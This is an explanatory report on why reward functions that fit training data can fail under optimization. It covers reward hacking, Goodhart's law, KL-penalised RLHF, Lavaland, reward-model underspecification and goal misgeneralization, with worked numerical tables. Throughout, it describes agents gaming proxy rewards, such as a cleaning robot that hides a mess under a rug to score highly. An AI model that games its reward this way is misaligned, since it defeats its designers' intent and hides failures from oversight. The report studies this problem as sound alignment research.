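# Why a reward function that matches its designer's intent on training data can still fail under optimization

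## What does it mean for a reward function to match what its designer wants?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an artificial agent does. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, treats a higher number as the goal, so behaviour that earns more of it becomes more frequent. Because the number stands in for what the designers want, they check it by scoring some examples, comparing the scores with their own judgement and fixing what looks wrong. A reward function can pass these checks and still produce harmful behaviour once the agent, or the process that trains it, optimizes the function by searching for whatever scores highest. Explaining how this happens requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and a distinction between at least three meanings of "match".

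### Agents, policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent. At each step it observes a state (the room temperature, say 65°F) and takes an action (turning the heater on or off). Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". More generally, a policy gives each action a probability in each state. The reward is +1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

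A trajectory is the sequence of temperatures and heater settings in one run, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards counting slightly less. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random, and training gradually shifts its policy towards actions that bring a higher return. The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π).

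The policy and the physics of the room together determine which trajectories the reward function scores. So when training changes the policy, the reward function has to score different trajectories.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the function that would score outcomes exactly as the designer intends. Usually nobody can write it down. The proxy reward is the function that training uses. For the thermostat, the two look nearly identical, but the occupants presumably want a comfortable room, while the reward depends on a sensor on one wall. A thermostat that controls only a heater can do little to exploit that difference. If it also controlled a fan that could blow warm air at the sensor, it could increase its reward without making the room more comfortable.

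In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a household robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together (1 point to 0), while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen (2 points to 1).

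Designers write some proxies by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* gives the usual reason, which is that a reward equal to the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that has never succeeded learns very little from such a reward, so designers substitute a denser one that gives points for apparent progress.

Other proxies are reward models, which researchers fit to human judgements. These are standard for language models, because few people could write a formula for a good answer but most can say which of two answers they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe, a three-stage process that OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

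1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. The result serves as the base policy, the one the agent has before optimization.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
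3. The base policy answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher. No human labelled anything at this stage.

For a chatbot of this kind, a trajectory has only one step. The prompt is the state, the entire answer is the action, and the episode ends after the answer.

Turning comparisons into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Most of the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a statistical survey. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

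P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the probability of choosing the higher-reward option to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot determine a reward's absolute level.

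In a test that split the InstructGPT labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers they had never seen 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so by this measure the reward model matched the data about as well as another labeller would. But most of the comparisons used answers from the base policy, with only some from policies that had already been through the third stage. The accuracy figures are therefore mainly evidence of how well the reward model judged the policy's answers before optimization.

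### Three senses of "matches on the training data"

When someone reports that a reward function matches the designer's intent on the training data, they may mean any of the following.

- **Score match:** the proxy gives the sampled cases the same scores as the true reward.
- **Rank match:** the proxy puts the sampled cases in the same order, whatever the scores.
- **Behaviour match:** an agent that optimizes the proxy in the training environments behaves well there.

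An example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. It borrows the office-cleaning robot that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses throughout, along with the paper's suggestion that such a robot might cover up a mess it should have cleaned.

| What the robot does in an evening | Share of evenings before optimization | True reward | Proxy with a score match | Proxy with a rank match |
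|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the mess | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweeps | 40% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sweeps and mops | 19.9% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Hides the mess under a rug | 0.1% | −2 | 8 | 12 |

If the designer reviews 200 randomly chosen evenings, there is an 82% chance that none involves the rug. In that case, the proxy agrees perfectly with the true reward on every evening reviewed, in its scores or at least in its ranking. The averages are also close: over the robot's ordinary behaviour, the true reward averages 2.19 and the score-matching proxy 2.20. But both proxies rate the evening with the rug as the best available, so when the robot optimizes either one, the true reward falls to −2. Neither a score match nor a rank match on the sampled evenings implies a behaviour match, because the optimized robot no longer has evenings like those.

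A behaviour match is stronger, because a designer who ran the optimizer and watched the result would have found the rug. But the test covers only the environments, the agent and the amount of optimization that the designer tried. The same proxy would pass in an office without rugs. The standard example of an environment that breaks a behaviour match is Lavaland, a simulated map in which a robot meets a type of terrain that its designer never considered. Changing the agent can also break the match. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned reward models to train new, randomly initialized policies and documented what they call relearning failures. Much earlier work had missed this problem because it judged a reward model by the agent trained alongside it.

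Definitions of failure also differ. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if switching between some pair of policies raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. They prove that, once all randomized policies count, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable, which makes the test a poor guide to actual damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the optimized policy with the base policy and counts it as reward hacking when the optimized policy earns less true reward. The cleaning robot meets this definition because its true reward fell from 2.19 to −2. The definition also suits this report's subject because it requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy but allows the two to diverge without limit in situations that policy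 rarely or never reaches.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a well-matched reward can still fail under optimization rests on these premises:

1. The data are finite, so most possible cases are missing from them.
2. Many reward functions fit the data equally well and disagree about the missing cases.
3. Optimization changes which cases occur.
4. Among the cases within the agent's reach, optimization favours those that the proxy scores too high.

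If all four hold, an agent that optimizes a proxy hard enough will tend to end up where the proxy gives too much reward.

Few people would dispute that data are finite or that optimization changes behaviour. Logically, many reward functions fit the data if any function is allowed, but real learning systems favour some functions over others, and they may favour the right ones. The premise about scores that are too high is probably the most important, because overestimates and underestimates have very different consequences. If the score-matching proxy had given the rug −12 instead of 8, it would still have been 10 points off the true value of −2, but nobody would have noticed, because the optimizer would have avoided the rug.

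These errors can be tiny on average. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model much like the table above. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a positive proxy reward γ, and the base policy produces them with probability ε. The proxy's mean squared error is then ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the error is 0.004, which most people would call an excellent fit. Strong enough optimization still leads to a policy that produces almost nothing but bad outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) also observes, on the way to a proof, that an overestimate in a region of very small probability is enough to concentrate the policy there.

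The size of the loss depends on how large the proxy's errors are, what the agent can reach and how hard it optimizes. The premises alone don't determine it, since they are compatible with a proxy whose worst error does almost no harm.

### Goodhart's law, KL divergence and optimization pressure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means the broader adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. The amount of bleach it uses may ordinarily be proportional to its success at cleaning, but the robot can also earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The law doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly, and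 researchers have since tried to make it quantitative. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point often reduces performance on the true objective.

Talking about "beyond some point" requires a measure of how far a policy has moved, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy μ and a base policy π, it is the average of log(μ(x)/π(x)) over the outputs x that μ produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If a cleaning robot's base policy sweeps and mops on about a fifth of evenings, a policy that always does so is 1.6 nats away. If the base policy hides the mess on one evening in a thousand, a policy that always hides it is 6.9 nats away. The rarer a behaviour was to begin with, the more divergence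 it takes to make it routine. InstructGPT's third stage subtracted a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, which Ouyang and colleagues say was meant to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for proxy reward. One can measure it by the amount of search. If the cleaning robot drew 1,000 possible evenings from its base policy and carried out the one with the highest proxy reward, it would hide the mess 63% of the time, since that is the chance of finding at least one such evening among the thousand. For training with a KL penalty, Dandapanthula and colleagues measure pressure by a number β. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, and the exact solution multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(β × proxy reward) and rescales so that the probabilities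 sum to 1. (Lambert and Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the penalty itself, so that in their notation a large β means weak optimization.) Applied to the score-matching proxy from the earlier table, the formula gives:

| β | Evenings with the mess under the rug | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0 |
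| 1 | 7.3% | 4.78 | 4.05 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 66.2% | 6.96 | 0.34 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 7.93 | −1.83 | 6.67 |

The proxy reward increases in each row of the table, while the true reward nearly doubles and then collapses. Experimenters have also measured this pattern in language models. A designer who stopped at β = 1 would have a better robot than before, and the proxy reward would show no sign of trouble.

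### When the reward is right and the agent still goes wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function, and its behaviour can look like the result of a faulty one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it shares its world with an expert bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated negative rewards. Visiting the spheres in order and following the partner had led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent had learned to follow the partner, which was not the intended goal.

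We can distinguish the two failures by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function in use. In goal misgeneralization the score is low, as it was for the agent among the spheres. In the failure discussed here the score is high, because the reward function itself is wrong outside the data. The two failures need different fixes. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent trained on 25-step episodes full of monsters kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes with the same reward fixed this. By contrast, more training on a faulty proxy would only make the agent better at hiding messes.

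Reward models somewhat blur the distinction between a wrong reward and unintended generalization. A reward model is learned, so it can generalize in an unintended way for the same reason an agent can, because several functions fit the same data. For the policy trained on it, though, the result is a wrong reward.

### From Wiener to "Concrete Problems"

Before the current methods existed, Wiener (1960) raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which describes a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. The machine would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably destroy humanity. Wiener warned that if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. The example already contains a proxy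 reward, substitute data and an optimizer. In a second example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a fast machine once it is running had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This advice is sound, but it includes no method for becoming sure. Confidence alone is not enough, since the designer who reviewed 200 evenings of cleaning was also quite sure.

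Amodei and colleagues turned the worry into a list of research problems. They looked for general causes that make good reward functions hard to write, and argued against blaming individual designers for bad ones. One cause is that a learned reward function over a very large space of inputs may have "pathologically high values" for some inputs, which an agent can find. They also distinguished a designer who writes down the wrong objective from one who can judge any single outcome correctly but has the resources to judge only a few. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers were closer to the second case. Amodei and colleagues warned that harmful behaviour in this case could come from "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

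## Why does agreement on the training data leave new situations undecided?

If a feature never varies in the cases a designer checks, reward functions that differ only in how they treat that feature will fit those cases equally well, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than the data. Lavaland is simple enough to show this with arithmetic.

### The missing weight in Lavaland

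*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves one cell at a time. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map replaces 5% of this mixture with lava, leaving 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

The reward for a trajectory is linear in terrain counts. Each terrain has a weight w, and the formula multiplies it by n, the number of steps the robot spends there:

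reward = w(target) × n(target) + w(dirt) × n(dirt) + w(grass) × n(grass) + w(lava) × n(lava)

In part of the experiment, the researchers used weights of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The table below applies these weights to some invented routes. Each run lasts 12 steps, and a robot that reaches the target early waits there and keeps collecting reward.

| Route | Grass | Dirt | Lava | Target | Reward if lava weighs −10 | Reward if lava weighs 0 | Reward if lava weighs +10 |
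|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map, across the grass | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Training map, dirt path | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Test map, across the lava | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | −12.7 | 7.3 | 27.3 |
| Test map, dirt path | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Every route on the training map spends zero steps on lava, so the last term of the formula is zero whatever the lava weight is, and the robot always takes the dirt path. Even a designer who scored every possible route on this map perfectly would have no evidence about the lava weight. On the test map, the lava shortcut beats the dirt path whenever that weight is above −0.8. A designer who never thought of lava has in effect set that weight to 0, so the robot drives through the lava.

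*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example. Alice is tuning a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first proxy penalizes only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover over a $7 nonstop flight that she would prefer. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the assistant switches to the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. The assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so nothing prompted her to penalize one. If it later has to choose between, say, an overnight nonstop flight at $6 and a daytime one at $8, it will buy the overnight flight, which costs her the equivalent of $9 when her $3 aversion to flying overnight is included.

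Both examples include a feature for the thing the designer forgot, but real problems rarely do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a harder version in which the robot observes each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. They fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled examples of grass, dirt and target. The samples included no lava, so lava receives whatever reward the formula gives for its 50 numbers. In another variant, a classifier with no label for lava first labels each cell as grass, dirt or target. Robots that followed the proxy did worse in this variant, because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

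### When two features always agree

In another Lavaland experiment, the proxy includes every feature. The robot has two sensors, and each reports whether a cell is grass, dirt or target. Both are always right on the training map, but on the test map one reports lava as grass and the other reports it as target.

Suppose the proxy gives weight a to the score from the sensor that will report grass on lava, and weight 1 − a to the score from the sensor that will report target. The sensors agree in training, so every training cell gets the correct score whatever the value of a. But a lava cell scores −0.2a + (1 − a), or 1 − 1.2a. That is −0.2, the same as grass, if a is 1, and +1, the same as the target, if a is 0. The weight can also lie outside this range. If a is 10, the training scores are still correct, but lava scores −11.

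This failure is probably harder to anticipate than a missing weight, which a designer could find by listing the terrain types and noticing that lava is absent. Here the designer has seen each sensor reading many times, and only the combination is new.

### What comparisons can identify

The same difficulty arises with reward models for language models, which learn from choices between answers. The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can identify only the directions in the weights that affect those differences.

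Suppose that in every pair the labellers see, the better answer is one unit more correct and one unit longer. A reward model that gives 2 points per unit of correctness and nothing for length predicts that people will choose the better answer 88% of the time. A model that gives 2 points per unit of length and nothing for correctness makes the same prediction. But if one answer is a unit longer and a unit less correct than the other, the correctness model predicts that people will choose it 12% of the time, and the length model predicts 88%.

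The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). This doesn't affect how a model ranks answers to a single prompt, but it matters when combining the scores of several models, because each may have learned different constants.

A large data set reduces the ambiguity. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Tens of thousands of comparisons could in principle determine that many weights, but only if they vary in every direction. The weight on a direction that barely varies remains very uncertain. If answers differ a hundredth as much in flattery as in length, the estimated weight on flattery will be roughly a hundred times less precise. Training also usually adjusts the whole network, so the features can change along with the weights.

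### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what would remain undecided even with infinite data. It groups all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless for a given purpose if every function in it leads to the same result, such as the same optimal policy.

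Comparisons between fragments of trajectories can determine the reward for every transition that can occur in the environment, provided that people compare all possible fragments and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This works only because people sometimes pick the worse fragment. If they pick the better one 88% of the time, we can infer that its total reward is 2 points higher. If they always picked it, we would learn only that it is better.

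Demonstrations, in which an expert performs the task, reveal less. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, they generate identical data, so no estimation method can tell them apart. It also restates a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. If the expert's choices follow a standard noisy model in a known environment, the ambiguity is essentially limited to "shaping", a bonus that the agent gains on reaching certain states and loses on leaving them, which never changes which policy is best.

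As long as the environment stays the same, the ambiguity is mostly harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find that if the agent can reach very different states in a new environment, it is impossible to guarantee that the ambiguity stays harmless, and the learned reward mostly depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others. They also prove that smaller changes to the environment can make the ambiguity harmful. For example, a robot might carry a tray across a wet floor and slip half the time. The true reward is +1 for a safe crossing and −1 for a slip, which averages 0. A reward of −9 for a safe crossing and +9 for a slip also averages 0, and demonstrations depend only on the average, so they fit both rewards equally well. On a wetter floor, where the robot slips 90% of the time, the true reward for crossing averages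 −0.8, but the other reward averages +7.2, so a robot that optimized it would seek out wet floors.

The theorem applies to demonstrations and similar data, and only when the reward depends on where an action leads. Comparisons of recorded trajectories would expose the faulty reward for slipping, because the labellers would see the slips, but a faulty reward for lava would go undetected if the training environment contained no lava.

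### Equal test scores, different models

These results show what is possible, but training might still reliably pick the right function. One way to check is to train the same model several times and see whether the copies agree. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, did this for systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predicting outcomes from health records. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. In some comparisons, the models differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. These models had nearly identical held-out scores but behaved differently in stress tests on inputs unlike the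 training data.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the better-known problem of data that favour the wrong rule. As an example of the latter, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so every well-trained copy of the classifier would probably have used them. Underspecified models, by contrast, fail in different ways from one another, which suggests that the data did not favour any one of their rules.

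Reward models show the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. Held-out accuracy hardly varied among the 25 reward models for each task and size. For the largest size on a summarization task, it was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet on summarization and on helpfulness, two reward models from different pretrained copies picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, at every size. Some of these choices were presumably near-ties. But reward models from other copies also rated the winning answers significantly lower than the model that had chosen them, and increasing model size did not eliminate this difference.

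*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for ten reward models that shared a network and training data and differed only in their final layers. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that spread may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers, but the paper concludes that the models differed by more than such shifts.

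The problem also arises when a program checks the answers instead of a learned reward model. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) studies this case in models that read images and text. It proves that, under certain assumptions, two policies can both earn the maximum reward in training and still differ by a fixed amount on answer formats that training never covered. The proof shows that the objective permits this difference, but it doesn't predict which policy a particular algorithm will find.

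### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the underlying problem with emeralds. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, and all were green. Goodman calls something "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

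Like grue, a reward function could equal the true reward on every case the designer reviewed and its opposite on all others. It would still pass any test that used only the reviewed cases.

Goodman's argument about grue implies that such a function isn't contrived merely because its definition mentions what someone has reviewed. The definition of grue similarly mentions a time. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to that person "green" would be the contrived word. Nothing in the form of the two languages makes one more natural than the other.

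Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose between hypotheses but doesn't prove that they choose correctly. Similarly, a reward model tends to rely on the features that its network represents most readily, and the designer usually did not pick those features.

### Smiling faces

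In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then using what they learned as the reward for much more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley-face from a human face. Hibbard also thought the scenario was contradictory, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to make that distinction. Hibbard had already revised the proposal so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement.

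Yudkowsky replied in a June 2006 email that the machine's intelligence does not matter. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smiley-faces, nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles, and by the time it can make them, correction comes too late. He found no relevant difference in Hibbard's revised version. His 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* added a small data set, with three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Rules that fit all these examples can still differ on whether molecular smiley-faces count as smiles. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and so 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into smiles and non-smiles.

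A network can learn the distinction from labelled examples of both kinds, as Hibbard argued, but someone must first think of molecular smiley-faces and label them, so the original data did not settle the matter. Telling the two apart also doesn't determine which of them should earn reward. Yudkowsky's count of the rules that fit the data doesn't measure how likely training is to select each one, and the outcome depends on that. For example, a present-day language model will readily classify molecular smiley-faces as not what anyone meant by happiness, although nobody labelled them for it.

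### Does old data say anything about new situations?

The strongest version of the argument would be that data about old situations contain no information about new ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states a theorem to this effect. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on unseen cases as random guessing, which is 50% with two labels and 90% with ten. Under that assumption, a designer who had correctly marked a million situations as safe or unsafe could only guess at the next one.

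But assuming that every labelling is equally likely is a very strong assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that it describes a world with almost no structure, where nearly all labellings are too random to compress. What designers want has more structure than that. So the claim holds if we assume nothing or assume pure disorder, but fails once we assume some structure. At least three kinds of assumption about structure are common.

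**Smoothness** is the assumption that similar situations have similar rewards. Suppose the true reward and the proxy each change by at most 1 point per unit of distance between situations. If they agree on a checked case, they can differ by at most 2 points at a distance of 1, and by at most 20 points at a distance of 10. This guarantee is useful near the data but becomes too loose to help far away. It also requires a sensible measure of distance and a reward without sudden jumps. Lava may look much like reddish dirt to a camera, but the true reward is far lower for lava. Checked cases can be used to estimate how steeply the reward changes between them, but not to detect a sudden drop beyond them.

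A preference for simplicity gives more definite answers, even far from the data. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, preferring simple labellings is sufficient for learning when the true labelling is simple. But in Lavaland, the simplest reward that fits the training map is arguably the one without a lava term, which sends the robot through the lava. Simplicity also depends on the language of description, as Goodman's riddle shows, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the word rather vague. The same work quotes a recent defence by Sterkenburg, based on statistical learning theory, that doesn't need to assume the truth is simple. However, that theory normally assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is false when the terrain changes.

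Choosing the simplest explanation works particularly badly for inferring what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Someone who eats a cake may want cake and plan well, or may want to avoid cake and choose actions that work against that goal. The paper proves that some absurd combinations of reward and planner are close to the simplest explanation of the behaviour, and argues that the sensible ones are not. People can still judge one another's preferences, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation.

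**Pretrained knowledge** may be the most useful of the three in practice. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a lot of text about lava, so it can score lava sensibly even if no labeller mentioned it. But the effect of this knowledge depends on the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

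Christian and colleagues found the same tendency across ten leading reward models, then found it again in models they trained themselves on identical data. After varying the source and amount of preference data, they describe the effect as "surprisingly durable". This shows that something other than the preference data filled the gaps, but not that pretrained knowledge fills them badly, since neither answer is wrong.

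The training data cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because it would be the same whether an assumption held everywhere or failed only in new situations. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) reach a compatible result for language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They calculate how badly a model could perform after a shift, but the calculation requires a figure for the strength of the unobserved variables, which they can infer only with labels from the new situation.

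A designer can get some evidence by withholding a terrain, for example by fitting the reward to dirt and targets and then checking how it scores grass. A good result would suggest that the learner's assumptions suit problems of this kind. But to conclude anything about lava, the designer would have to assume that lava differs from the training terrain in much the same way as grass does.

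## How does optimization lead an agent to behaviour the data never covered?

The robot in Lavaland encountered lava because somebody moved it to a new map. The cleaning robot that hid its mess under a rug stayed in the same, unchanged office, but training changed its behaviour, which led to evenings unlike any the designer had reviewed.

### Shift from outside and shift from the optimizer

Distributional shift can come from outside the agent, when the environment changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts such changes by the part of the problem they affect and tests them on an agent that must cross a grid to a target without hitting obstacles. In one test, the agent starts on the right-hand side instead of at the bottom. In another, obstacles that stood still in training move one cell at every step. A designer can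 list many such changes before training because they don't depend on what the agent learns.

The rug is different because the reward function itself causes the shift by changing which cases the policy produces. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, call this "policy-induced distribution shift". They point out that a small prediction error on the base policy's outputs does not by itself guarantee a good optimized policy, because optimization can amplify mild errors where the reward is large. The right test cases are also hard to collect in advance, since they depend on the reward function being tested.

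The two kinds of shift often act together. The Lavaland test map introduces lava, so even a robot wandering at random would touch it now and then. Optimization makes crossing the lava routine, because a robot that optimizes a proxy with a lava weight of 0 crosses it whenever that route is shorter.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the usual procedure may not reach the best policy, even with unlimited training and unlimited data from the base policy. Such a model will have errors somewhere, and training minimizes them on the base policy's outputs rather than on those the optimized policy produces.

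Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer's true reward is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. This reward peaks at 200 words. The base policy writes answers of up to 100 words, with all lengths equally common, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best fit is 3x + 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 points on the base policy's answers, and more data from that policy would not change it. But the line keeps rising past 200 words, where the true reward falls, so optimizing against it leads the policy to write longer and longer answers. At 500 words, the proxy reward is 15.2 and the true reward is −5.

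### Why a point of error counts as much as a point of merit

The first section gave the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, and deriving it shows what happens to overrated outputs. Let π be the base policy, f the proxy reward and β the optimization pressure. Training looks for the policy μ that maximizes

average of f under μ − (1/β) × KL(μ, π)

The proof that Dandapanthula and colleagues give begins with a candidate answer:

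π_f(x) = π(x) × e^(βf(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π(x) × e^(βf(x)) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for f and substituting the result into the objective gives

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(μ, π_f)

The first term does not depend on μ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at μ = π_f. This reweighting is called exponential tilting.

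Tilting has a simple effect on the odds between any two outputs a and b. It multiplies them by e^(β × (f(a) − f(b))). If we write the proxy as the true reward h plus an error e, the multiplier splits into two factors:

e^(β × (h(a) − h(b))) × e^(β × (e(a) − e(b)))

The factors have the same form, so a point of error changes an output's odds exactly as much as a point of merit. If the proxy overrates an output by 1 point relative to its rivals, the output's odds grow by an extra factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 5 and 22,026 at β = 10. Underrating an output by 1 point divides its odds by the same factor, but the output can lose only the probability it started with, while an overrated output can gain nearly all the probability in the distribution.

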